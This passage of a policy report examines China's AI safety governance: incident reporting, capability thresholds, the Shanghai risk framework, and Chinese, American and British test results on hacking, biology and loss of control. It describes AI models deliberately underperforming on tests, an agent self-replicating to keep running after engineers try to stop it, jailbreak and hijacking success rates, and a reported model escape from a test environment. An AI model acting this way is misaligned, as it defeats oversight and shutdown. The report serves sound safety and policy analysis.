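The engineers could record the event under "abnormal behaviour" or "other", but its severity grade would be misleading. The hospitals' service still works, they have lost no money and nobody has been harmed, so the event would be Level 4 on all three criteria and get a routine report. It might not even count as an incident under the binding measures, which require both harm to networks, systems or data and a negative effect on the country, society or the economy.

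Suspending the hospitals' service wouldn't stop the copy either. Officials would have to find the company renting out the server and persuade it to shut the machine down, which would be harder if the server were abroad. The national plan's rule on incidents that might grow would justify an immediate report, but only if an engineer realised how serious the copying could become. The guidelines would not help the engineer much in judging this, since they never mention loss of control.

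The guidelines would also be hard to apply to a model that escaped from its developer before release, because they are for service providers and there would not yet be a service to suspend.

### Capability thresholds as early warning

Zhang and colleagues propose dealing with such dangers earlier by requiring frontier safety policies in the first two phases. They compare this to building codes that prevent fires, rather than fire escapes. Anthropic published the first such policy in 2023, and twelve companies had one by December 2025.

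Providers would submit the policy with their other filing documents. It would have to name several dangerous capabilities beyond the current model's, and the safeguards the developer would apply at each threshold. Regulators could set the thresholds or let developers set them.

Suppose a developer decides that a model is dangerous once it can break into a simulated hospital network in half of its attempts, and sets an early-warning threshold at 20%. Successive versions of the model succeed in 5%, 12% and 24% of attempts. The third version is still below the 50% danger level, but it crosses the early-warning threshold, so the developer protects the weights more strictly, limits access and tells the CAC. The developer chose these safeguards in advance, so it doesn't need to invent them during a crisis.

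This could also help fill the legal gap before a model's release. A policy filed with one model would set thresholds for its successors, so the developer could have commitments in place while training the next model and using it internally. The CAC could check those commitments at the next filing, although the dangerous period might be over by then.

Early warning works only if progress between tests is small enough. If the score rose from 12% to 60% in the next version, the warning would come no earlier than the danger. A model could also stay below every threshold by deliberately doing badly in tests. This problem does not arise in China's earthquake monitoring, to which Zhang and colleagues compare capability tests. Testers can reduce it by varying the tests and examining how the model works internally, but a low score would still be weaker evidence of safety than a high score is of danger.

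Zhang and colleagues accept that the policies would work less well against unforeseen threats, and that companies that audit themselves may underreport problems. They also give evidence that voluntary promises are unreliable. In Seoul in 2024, twenty AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, but eight, including all three Chinese signatories, had not done so by December 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. These cases support making the policies compulsory, but compulsory policies would achieve little if their thresholds were too high.

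The proposal would also require TC260 to change its guidelines. A developer whose model crosses a threshold would have no incident to grade or report, because the model has not yet harmed anyone. TC260 could fix this by making the crossing itself reportable. Zhang and colleagues also want a dedicated channel between frontier developers and the authorities, which could carry such reports.

### Have the procedures been used?

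China already has a general channel for reporting cybersecurity incidents. Companies and members of the public can report by phone (12387), WeChat or fax, or through CNCERT's website or email address. The channel accepts reports of incidents involving AI, but it isn't specifically for them.

As of December 2026, there were no widely reported cases of officials grading an AI incident under TC260's guidelines, or of a national exercise for an AI emergency. Either could have happened without wide coverage, because companies hold drills in private and the national plan requires officials to publish investigations of only the gravest emergencies. Outsiders therefore have little evidence of how well the procedures work.

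The closest public example of a Chinese response to an AI emergency is the state's handling of the AI agent OpenClaw in early 2026. CNCERT warned that OpenClaw might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important production data. Regulators restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies. The AI Industry Alliance, a state-backed trade body, told organisations to monitor agents in real time and shut them down as soon as they found a risk.

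Officials acted quickly and were willing to restrict OpenClaw, a popular product, before it had caused a disaster. But the episode mainly tested prevention and early warning. Users could uninstall OpenClaw, and the authorities did not have to find and stop an agent that kept running after its owner tried to switch it off.

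## Which Chinese institutions assess dangerous capabilities, and by what thresholds?

At least four Chinese institutions test AI models for dangerous capabilities, and the CnAISDA network represents several of the country's institutes abroad. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI have written the fullest set of thresholds for deciding which test results are too dangerous. No law requires developers to take the tests or apply the thresholds, but some of the people who work on them also draft official standards.

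### Who tests models

| Body | Tie to the state | Access to models | Main published work on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAICT | Research institute under the industry ministry | Mainly models that companies register | AI Safety Benchmark, with mostly anonymous results |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Government-supported, non-profit | Full access to its own models | Risk framework and two technical reports |
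| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Serves the city of Beijing | No special access on record | ForesightSafety Bench |
| Concordia AI | None; a social enterprise | No special access on record | Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform |
| CnAISDA | Network with government support | Does no testing | Joint statements and company commitments |

CAICT has the most regular programme. It launched its benchmark in April 2024 and recruits companies through the AI Industry Alliance (AIIA). ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) describes the latest round, in which companies register in June and July, and CAICT then issues certificates and publicises the results. The tests cover models, development platforms, applications such as AI smartphones, automated security work and infrastructure. The coding-model tests come closest to measuring a dangerous capability, because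 CAICT has used them to check how often an amateur could get complete attack code.

Version 2.0 of CAICT's benchmark, released in February 2026, added a frontier category that includes self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. But AI Safety in China found that the tests announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new benchmark, and could not tell when the rest would follow. Registration is voluntary, so a company that expects a bad result can stay away. CAICT has also left model names out of most of its published results, so a hospital choosing a model can't use those results to avoid a risky one.

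Shanghai AI Laboratory probably has the strongest technical skills of the five. It trains its own models, including the InternLM series, so its researchers can study a model's internal workings as well as its answers. It also runs OpenCompass, a platform with hundreds of tests. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes it as China's closest equivalent to an engineering-focused evaluation laboratory, but points out a conflict of interest, since it may judge models that compete with its own. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues found little public evidence that it can legally demand unreleased models from companies such as Alibaba or DeepSeek, or that its findings affect whether regulators approve a product.

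The Beijing institute, which Zeng Yi directs, serves the city much as a national safety institute serves a country. Its ForesightSafety Bench covers agents that act on their own, AI used in science, robots, and catastrophic and existential risks. According to Graylin and colleagues, a division of labour is emerging in which Shanghai builds the testing infrastructure and Beijing works out which risks to test for and why. The division isn't strict, because the Shanghai laboratory has published its own list of risks.

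Concordia AI is the only one of the five outside the state system. It launched version 2.0 of its monitoring platform on 19 July 2026 and publishes regular reports on risk trends across models (Concordia AI, 2026). It is less independent of industry than of government, since it wrote its latest framework with Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), a leading developer.

### Why CnAISDA is a network

CnAISDA debuted in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI summit. Its backers called it China's version of an AI safety institute, but Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, concluded from dozens of interviews that its main job is to speak for China. They found no sign of a separate staff or budget. Its website was only in English, and its address and telephone number were at Tsinghua University.

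After Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes in November 2023, several Chinese groups seemed to bid for the same role. New institutes opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese safety institute. Forming a network let the government join the international discussion without choosing one of these groups, and without imposing tests on Chinese developers when it wanted AI to revive economic growth. The network's members include Tsinghua, CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

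CnAISDA's name puts "safety" before "development" in English but reverses the order in Chinese. Its founding statement also differs between the two languages. The English version calls for scientists and governments to "set early warning thresholds" for AI that may threaten humanity, while the Chinese version calls for early warning (预警) without mentioning thresholds.

Under this arrangement, no Chinese body was responsible for testing frontier models before release, comparing the results and telling the government which ones were dangerous. Singer and colleagues suggested that the World AI Conference in July 2025 would be an early test of CnAISDA's domestic influence. CnAISDA ran the first plenary session on safety there, and Concordia AI reports that Huo Fupeng, an official of the economic planning commission, publicly confirmed that the government had supported the network's creation.

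Since then, the network's members have changed more than the network itself. CAICT has widened its benchmark, and Shanghai AI Laboratory has published more risk assessments. After the 2026 conference, Graylin and colleagues argued that foreigners had been wrong to look for a single Chinese safety institute, because several specialised bodies now share the work. But they still thought China had to combine these bodies' strengths in a trusted, independent national evaluator. The gap that the Carnegie researchers found in 2025 has therefore narrowed but not closed.

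### The Shanghai risk framework

Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, first suggested yellow and red lines in 2024 as part of his "45-degree law", which holds that safety should improve in step with capability, like a line rising at 45 degrees on a graph. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) presents the yellow line as an addition to Anthropic's responsible scaling policy. Models above the yellow line need stricter checks than the basic testing that is enough for models below it.

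The laboratory and Concordia AI turned this idea into version 1.0 of the Shanghai risk framework in July 2025. It covered seven areas:

- cyberattack
- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
- AI that carries out AI research without control
- strategic deception and scheming
- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems

The last four are all ways people could lose control of AI. Version 2.0, from July 2026, has red lines for cyberattack, biological risks, chemical risks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a companion volume from Concordia AI and Z.AI, explains the method and adapts it to open-weight models.

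A red line is an outcome that the developer must not allow. One example is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents", which Zhang and colleagues quote from the first version. Yellow lines are warning signs on the way there, such as a high score on a test of hazardous biology. A score alone doesn't show that anyone will be harmed, so assessors also need a threat scenario. Tse and colleagues build one from four elements:

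- **Deployment environment:** where the model runs, who uses it, and who can supervise it.
- **Threat source:** who or what could cause the harm, such as a criminal, a careless operator or a misaligned model.
- **Enabling capability:** what the model must be able to do, especially any "bottleneck" ability without which the harm could not happen.
- **Societal resilience:** how well society could withstand the harm and recover from it.

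The first three elements determine the level of danger, and the fourth determines how much of it society can absorb. The same model could therefore be acceptable in a country where DNA suppliers screen orders for dangerous sequences, but not in one where they don't. Tse and colleagues recommend judging the elements together instead of testing each one separately. This suits a complicated subject, but it also gives a company plenty of room to argue that the model it wants to release is acceptable.

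The developer then places the model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Meaning | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable | Deploy with standard safeguards and keep monitoring |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with extra measures | Get authorisation, check users' identities, restrict what goes in and out of the model, and supervise its uses |
| Red | Risk is unacceptable | Restrict deployment or further development |

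A model can move back to a safer zone if the developer reduces the risk and reassesses it. Within the company, risk committees and review boards oversee the process, and they need enough independence to block a release that the sales department has already promised to customers.

### One risk from test to decision

For example, a company might worry that a coding agent it has built could copy itself to an outside server. The numbers in this example do not come from the framework.

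The company begins with a scenario in which an agent works on the company's own cloud system, with internet access and an account that can rent servers. The threat source is the model itself, which might copy itself to finish a task that an engineer had tried to stop. To succeed, it would have to find its own weights, rent a machine, start the copy there and keep it running. Renting is the bottleneck, because the other abilities are of little use without a machine to run the copy on.

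Testers then build an imitation of the cloud system, cut off from the real internet, and try hard to get the agent to replicate. In 100 attempts, it finds the weights 80 times but gets a copy running 12 times. The company had set its yellow line at ten successes, so the agent enters the yellow zone even though it has never tried to escape in normal use.

The review board could now let the engineers keep using the agent if they move the weights to a separate system and remove the account that rents servers. These changes make the environment safer without changing the model's abilities. The testers repeat the exercise under the new conditions, and the agent fails every time. If a later version got around the restrictions and kept its copy running after engineers tried to delete it, the board should treat that as crossing a red line and suspend the agent's use, and perhaps its further training.

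The framework calls for analysis to start before development and continue throughout, so a company could make this decision during the months of internal use that Chinese law leaves largely unregulated. Tse and colleagues also want developers to test again after any important change to a model's training, design, tools or release method.

A low score is also misleading if the agent failed the test on purpose. Tse and colleagues want developers to disclose whether their safety monitors read a model's whole chain of reasoning or only its final answer, and what risk remains. This would help outsiders judge how far to trust a low score, though it wouldn't reveal the model's real ability.

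Shanghai AI Laboratory has applied the thresholds itself. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) placed every model it tested in the green or yellow zones. Liu, Yu and colleagues updated the assessment in February 2026 under the same title, covering five risks, including self-replication and uncontrolled AI research.

### Stricter lines for open weights

Once the weights are public, a developer can no longer carry out the yellow-zone checks on users, requests and deployment. Tse and colleagues therefore keep the red and yellow lines of version 2.0 but want open-weight models to trigger them at a lower level of capability. They also want developers to measure what a well-resourced attacker could get the model to do after retraining it to remove its safeguards, because testing only the version with safeguards would underestimate the danger.

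In the yellow zone, the developer should release the model in stages or only to approved users. In the red zone, it should postpone the release. If new evidence puts a model in the red zone after its release, hosting platforms and other companies have to limit the damage as best they can.

The companion volume does not list loss of control among the risks that open weights make worse, because Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that open weights worsen it. The red line for loss of control still applies, so a developer should not publish a model that crosses it. The omission is debatable, because the original developer could not switch off an escaped agent built on an open-weight model, and few incidents have occurred that could supply evidence either way.

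### What companies have promised

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent, signed the AIIA's Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. Zhang and colleagues report that the signatories promised to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards, including by having people attack them to find weaknesses. They also promised to fix vulnerabilities quickly. The commitments did not require companies to say which results would make them hold a model back.

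The AIIA and CAICT released a new version of the commitments at the CnAISDA plenary in July 2025. Signatories now also promised to assess the abuse of AI in high-risk settings and to take part in international discussions of safety. According to Concordia AI, the new text did not define the frontier risks it mentioned, and it dropped the original's mention of agents and robots. Five more companies signed, including the equipment maker ZTE and the phone maker Honor. A website summarised 43 ways companies were carrying out their commitments, but too generally to show what any particular company did. In February 2026, 13 companies signed separate commitments on agents.

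ByteDance reportedly formed an AI data and safety department in August 2026, but this is limited evidence that the company is concerned about frontier risk. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) puts the department on the same level as Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, which suggests that it has some influence. But the department grew out of a data team, and its reported work is to find, generate, clean and check training data. Selecting data carefully can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, but the article does not mention tests for hacking or loss of control.

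METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published frontier safety policies, none of them Chinese. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability, but it did not publish the results. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* criticized the company for apparently doing no safety testing before it released version 3.2 in late 2025. DeepSeek may have tested the model without disclosing it, but outsiders cannot check.

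Z.AI has come closest to publishing thresholds. The open-weight framework it co-wrote came out in November 2026, more than two years after its promise in Seoul. The framework adopts the Shanghai lines as advice to developers in general, but does not commit Z.AI to suspend the release of a model that crosses one. More encouragingly, the company held back the weights of GLM-5.3 because the model had become better at finding and exploiting software flaws, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. Selected security partners tested the model first, and Z.AI published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

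According to The Next Web, Moonshot said in October 2026 that removing cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data had lowered the model's score on a hacking test. This shows that Moonshot measured a dangerous capability, but not what score would have stopped it from releasing the model.

### Can voluntary lines become binding?

These promises are not binding, and the companies have reasons to do as little as possible. Graylin and colleagues' contacts at the 2026 conference said that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as compliance with government rules, which they already find burdensome. Loss of control, they said, was largely absent from the laboratories' priorities. Several blamed American limits on chip sales, arguing that laboratories short of computing power will cut back on testing. Companies that want more chips have an interest in making this argument, but thorough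 testing does take computing power away from training.

The law does little to change these incentives. Zhang Linghan, the Beijing law professor, says China does not require regular adversarial testing of frontier models. In an interview that ChinAI quotes, she says the system relies mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government".

Chinese standards often begin as drafts by institutes like these, and Sheehan and Singer note that the institutes also helped write TC260's framework. Zhou and a CAICT official are among the leaders of the committee's AI working group, so the people who designed the Shanghai thresholds and the CAICT benchmark are well placed to propose them as national standards. The technical document with TC260's pass marks for chatbots is a precedent, as it led to a national standard 14 months later.

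The precedent is more encouraging about the route than about the content, because measuring whether an agent could escape is harder than checking a chatbot's answers. Sheehan and Singer describe the science of evaluation as immature in China and elsewhere. The working group did not put capability thresholds among its first priorities in 2026, so a company whose model crosses a yellow line still answers only to its own review board.

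## What have tests of Chinese models found?

Published tests suggest that the best Chinese models have become much better at hacking, and that people can often get round their safeguards. There is less evidence about biological and chemical weapons. The evidence on loss of control is mostly indirect, such as tests of whether a model answers honestly. Some of the least favourable results come from Chinese institutes.

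### CAICT's tests of coding models

CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute, has published the most detailed figures of any state-linked body. In 2025 it tested 15 open-source models that write code: nine of Alibaba's Qwen models, four of Zhipu's GLM models and two from DeepSeek, according to ChinAI. CAICT rated two high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable", apparently the mildest grade.

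Concordia AI reports the figures behind these ratings. When people without expertise asked for attack code in ordinary language, they got working code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could have caused real harm without any changes. When testers used advanced tricks to get around the safeguards, the models refused less than 40% of the time. When testers gave them existing code to rewrite for a malicious purpose, the models resisted in 53.7% of cases. CAICT saw less potential for misuse in tasks that asked models to explain code in words.

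The 32.7% reflects both ability and willingness, since a model could have lowered it by refusing or by being too weak to write working code. CAICT included no foreign models in this test, so the results can't show whether Chinese coding models are more dangerous than American ones. Its report also did not discuss biological, chemical or nuclear risks, which surprised Concordia AI because CAICT's president had stressed their importance in public.

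CAICT's other findings concern reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. CAICT and the financial technology company Ant Group tested DeepSeek's R1 and found that 6% of its chains of reasoning touched on sensitive categories. CAICT called this a new type of content risk, since a chatbot may display something unacceptable in its reasoning even if its final answer is acceptable. Another Chinese reasoning model, which CAICT did not name, produced harmful content at three times the earlier rate when testers tried to manipulate it. Researchers at Peking University found that certain harmless phrases, and even random characters, could trap R1 in reasoning that never ended.

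CAICT's 2026 round again covers coding models and adds a test of how autonomously AI can write code. Companies volunteer to take part in the round, so even a full set of published results might make Chinese models look safer than they are.

### Shanghai AI Laboratory's assessments

Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested a wider range of dangers on about 20 or more Chinese and Western models. It sorts the results into the green, yellow and red zones of the Shanghai risk framework. In its 2025 assessment, no model crossed the yellow line for cyberattack or for AI research without human control. Most were green for self-replication and deception, although some reasoning models were yellow. Most models were yellow for persuasion because they were good at changing people's minds. The laboratory could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone for biology and chemistry, and it acknowledged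 needing more detailed threat scenarios to say more.

Its researchers also worked with two other Chinese institutions on PACEbench, a more realistic test of hacking. In PACEbench, the model may face several computers without knowing which are vulnerable, or may have to combine several flaws, and some targets have working defences. Many older tests give the model one target with one known flaw. According to Concordia AI, seven frontier models completed some of the simple tasks in 2025 but did much worse on networks of several computers. None got past real defences such as a web application firewall. The researchers concluded that the models did not yet pose a significant threat in real attacks.

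In February 2026 the laboratory updated its assessment, using 17 complex PACEbench scenarios. It found that recent reasoning models were significantly more persuasive than earlier ones, and that contaminating only 1% to 5% of a model's data with falsehoods could make the model dishonest about unrelated subjects. TC260's 2024 document lets developers use a source of training data in which up to 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. The two percentages are not directly comparable, since illegal content need not be false. But the finding suggests that TC260's limit, which was chosen to keep chatbots' answers acceptable, may be too loose to prevent a model from becoming dishonest.

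The update also covers agents that change as they work, by adding to their own memory and collecting new tools. Such an agent could pass a test and behave differently days later, even if its developer hasn't retrained it. China's filing rules require providers to report changes to a service, but they don't address this gradual change.

### How Concordia AI's risk index works

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tracks models from 15 leading Chinese and foreign developers in four areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. It runs the same tests on every model, so readers can compare Chinese and Western models directly.

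In each area, a model receives two scores. The Capability Score measures how well it performs tasks that could be dangerous, such as finding a flaw in a program. The Safety Score measures how safely it behaves and how well its safeguards work, for example how often it refuses harmful requests. Concordia AI combines the two into a Risk Index, which is higher for models that are more capable and less safe. Its public summary, *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, reports percentage changes in the index but not its formula or values.

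The summary does explain a related measure, the "Risk Pareto Frontier". A model is on this frontier if no other model is both more capable and less safe. Suppose model A scores 80 for capability and 40 for safety, model B scores 70 and 60, and model C scores 90 and 75. B is off the frontier because A is more capable and less safe. C is on it because no model is more capable. A is on it too, because the only more capable model, C, is also safer. Most of the models Concordia AI found on the frontier were reasoning models. They were far more capable than other models but had roughly the same safety scores.

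In the monitor's first report, for the third quarter of 2025, the highest Risk Index had risen over the previous year by 31% for cyberattack, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. These figures use a cumulative maximum, the highest value any model has reached so far, which can never fall and which a single high-risk model can raise. The 50% rise for loss of control therefore shows that at least one model set a new record, but not that the typical model had become riskier.

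Results varied even among developers from the same country. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low risk indices in all four areas, and were the only families that always scored above 80 on a test using 31 ways of getting round safeguards. But loss-of-control risk rose sharply for Grok, another American family. Indices for three Chinese families, DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax, rose and then fell in the other three areas, while the biology index for Tencent's Hunyuan rose steeply.

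Taken together, the Chinese and Western models tested had weak biological safeguards. On one set of harmful biology questions, only 15% of models refused more than 80% of the time, and 35% refused less than 20% of the time. Four models, including OpenAI's o4-mini, did better than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

Loss of control is harder to measure, so Concordia AI relies partly on an honesty test called MASK. Only four models scored above 80, and 30% scored below 50. A low score is a sensible early warning because a model that misrepresents its abilities would be difficult to supervise. But honesty is only a proxy, since a model could lie on the test without resisting an operator, or answer honestly and still continue a task after someone tells it to stop.

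By the first quarter of 2026, safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety stagnated, according to the report Concordia AI published on 29 May. One possible reason is that developers know how to train a model to refuse a request for a weapon, and can check the result by asking again, but have no equally simple method for making a model honest about its own behaviour. The monitor also covers foreign developers, so the finding is not only about Chinese companies.

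On 12 August, a few weeks after launching version 2.0 of the platform, Concordia AI reported that the indices had risen severalfold, compared with 17% to 50% in the first report, and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Changes to the tests or the formula between versions could explain some of the increase, so it is not a reliable measure of how much more dangerous AI became in a few months. A rise is still credible, because British and American testers also saw hacking ability jump in 2026.

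### American tests of safeguards

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, has tested a series of Chinese models since 2025. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate frontier models from China.

In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones. It tested their resistance to jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's safeguards, and to agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow the hidden instructions as agents built on American frontier models. In simulation, hijacked agents sent fraudulent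 emails, ran malware and stole users' passwords.

By July 2026, test results were more mixed, as CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows. None of 31 publicly available hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, which was probably the most capable open-weight model when Z.ai released it that June. When CAISI used software to search for new attacks, the model resisted them for longer than other open-weight models but not for as long as closed American ones. It also refused most of the openly malicious cyber requests, even with a jailbreak. These results show that a leading Chinese open-weight model need not be as easy to hijack as DeepSeek's were, but they do not show that any one developer improved, because Z.ai and DeepSeek are different companies.

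CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks in which it had to work as an agent and build an exploit for a software flaw, with no malicious purpose stated, and the model refused none of them. A safeguard that reacts to openly criminal wording will not stop an attacker who leaves out the criminal purpose. But refusing all such tasks would also hinder security researchers, who need the same kind of help for legitimate work.

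GLM-5.2 also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail, although it answered fewer than the other Chinese models in the test. CAISI graded whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct, so some of the detail might have been useless to someone trying to make a weapon.

These comparisons show what users would encounter, not how well each company trained its model. CAISI tested the American models with the filters that their developers run on their own servers, and the Chinese models without such filters, as they would run if downloaded. The comparison is fair for a buyer choosing between a closed service and a downloaded model. But Z.AI's own online service might refuse more requests, and a determined attacker could remove the downloaded model's refusals altogether. CAISI did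 not test versions altered in this way.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Testers usually express a Chinese model's lag as the age of the American model that performs about as well. Today's best models can find flaws, and a shorter lag gives defenders less time to fix them before anyone can download a model with similar abilities.

In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated that it was about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI 2026). DeepSeek had reported scores level with those of models only two months old. Some of CAISI's tests were not public, so developers could not have trained on those questions. CAISI also chose its tests before seeing any results, while DeepSeek could choose which results to report.

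CAISI estimates overall ability with item response theory, a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability level and each task a difficulty level, and the chance that a model solves a task depends only on the difference between the two. On CAISI's scale, each additional 200 points roughly triples a model's odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, a gap of 460 points, which multiplies the odds by about 13. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

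A single number hides differences between subjects. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were nearly equal in mathematics, but GPT-5.5 solved 71% of a set of hacking challenges and DeepSeek V4 Pro an estimated 32%. Hacking ability is therefore better judged from cyber tests alone. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran such tests in July 2026 for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), using 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level, and longer simulated attacks on whole networks.

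| Model | Tester and subject | American model with similar results | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, overall ability | GPT-5 | 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall ability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
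| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated network attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The two governments' testers used different tasks but both found that GLM-5.2's hacking ability matched that of the same American model, which makes the four-month figure more convincing. The gap had narrowed from the six to ten months that AISI measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. But the most recent jump in American hacking ability, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, came only in April 2026. AISI cautioned that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will make the same jump as quickly.

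Estimates of the overall gap are more disputed. CAISI's chart shows the United States' lead growing, while The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cites an index from the independent tester Artificial Analysis that shows a fairly steady gap. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months in late November.

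Price also affects how useful a model is to an attacker. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of the two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one Claude run. DeepSeek's model got less far in each attempt. Repeated attempts would help with a step it managed only occasionally, but not with one beyond its abilities.

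### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested it together within a week. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it was better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but well behind the best American models.

ExploitBench tests models on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. A model scores points for each stage it reaches between causing a crash and taking full control. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached full control, while the most capable models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws. In CAISI's report two weeks earlier, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on the same benchmark, so a difference of two or three points may mean very little.

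The institutes also had Kimi K3 attempt a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 step 17 and the most capable American models between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the best two models. With so few attempts, Kimi K3's true success rate could plausibly be below 1% or above 40%.

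The institutes concluded from the one success that Kimi K3 can attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result is compatible with PACEbench's earlier finding that models could not get past working defences, although PACEbench tested older models.

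The institutes ran the capability tests on the American models without their developers' additional filters, to measure what the models could do. Kimi K3's safeguards were on but did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The comparison therefore overstates how much more useful the American models would be to an ordinary criminal, who would have to get past the filters.

In August 2026 the American cybersecurity firm Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3 had got out of a test environment. Frontier Security ran the test independently, using software that the British government's AISI gives away (Insurance Journal, 2026). The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) describes the environment as the British government's, but the escape did not happen during an AISI evaluation. Unlike models in some other incidents that summer, Kimi K3 did not try to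 break into other companies' websites. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all had similar breaches, so the episode is poor evidence that Chinese models are unusually hard to control. But anyone can download Kimi K3 and run it in an environment less secure than a test laboratory's.

### How far to trust the scores

A model's score can be too low or too high. TC260 warns that a model that recognises a test may deliberately do badly. A model may also cheat, which would make a weak model look strong, and CAISI has published a write-up on how models cheat in tests of agents. Cheating can be visible in the record of what an agent did, but deliberate failure can look exactly like lack of ability.

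Foreign testers may also fail to elicit a Chinese model's full abilities. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics using a prompt supplied by Z.AI, and found that scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. AISI made no special effort to adapt its set-up to open-weight models and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. A hacking group with time to experiment might get better results from the same models.

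Language can also change the results. CAISI found that Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, but 7% in English. Political answers are a special case because Chinese law requires developers to control them. But if training can make a model's political answers depend on the language, its refusals of dangerous requests might also depend on it. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 does not break down those refusals by language, so it doesn't show whether someone asking in Chinese would get more or less help.

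A high hacking score also does not directly measure harm, since defenders use the same skills. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. None of the tests measures whether attackers or defenders gain more.

Foreign evaluators, like the Chinese institutes, have their own interests. CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which wants American companies to win. When CAISI published the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. This interest may affect which models CAISI tests and which results it puts first, though it does not make the measurements wrong.

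Politicians can also use the limits of testing as an argument. In a November report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that they may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations would miss. This could be true of any model, including American ones, and no good test result could disprove it. The concern that Chinese models will help with hacking is better supported, because CAICT, Concordia AI, CAISI and AISI have all found weak safeguards against this despite their different interests.

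## How does Beijing handle cyber and weapons risks from open-weight and foreign models?

Most of China's leading developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can exploit the weak safeguards that testers have found in those models. Beijing has allowed developers to keep publishing them. In October 2026 it proposed export controls that would ban sending certain AI hacking tools abroad, but the draft would let a developer publish a frontier model under an automatic licence. Officials have been blunter about American models, which they cannot inspect or regulate.

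### Why Beijing favours open weights

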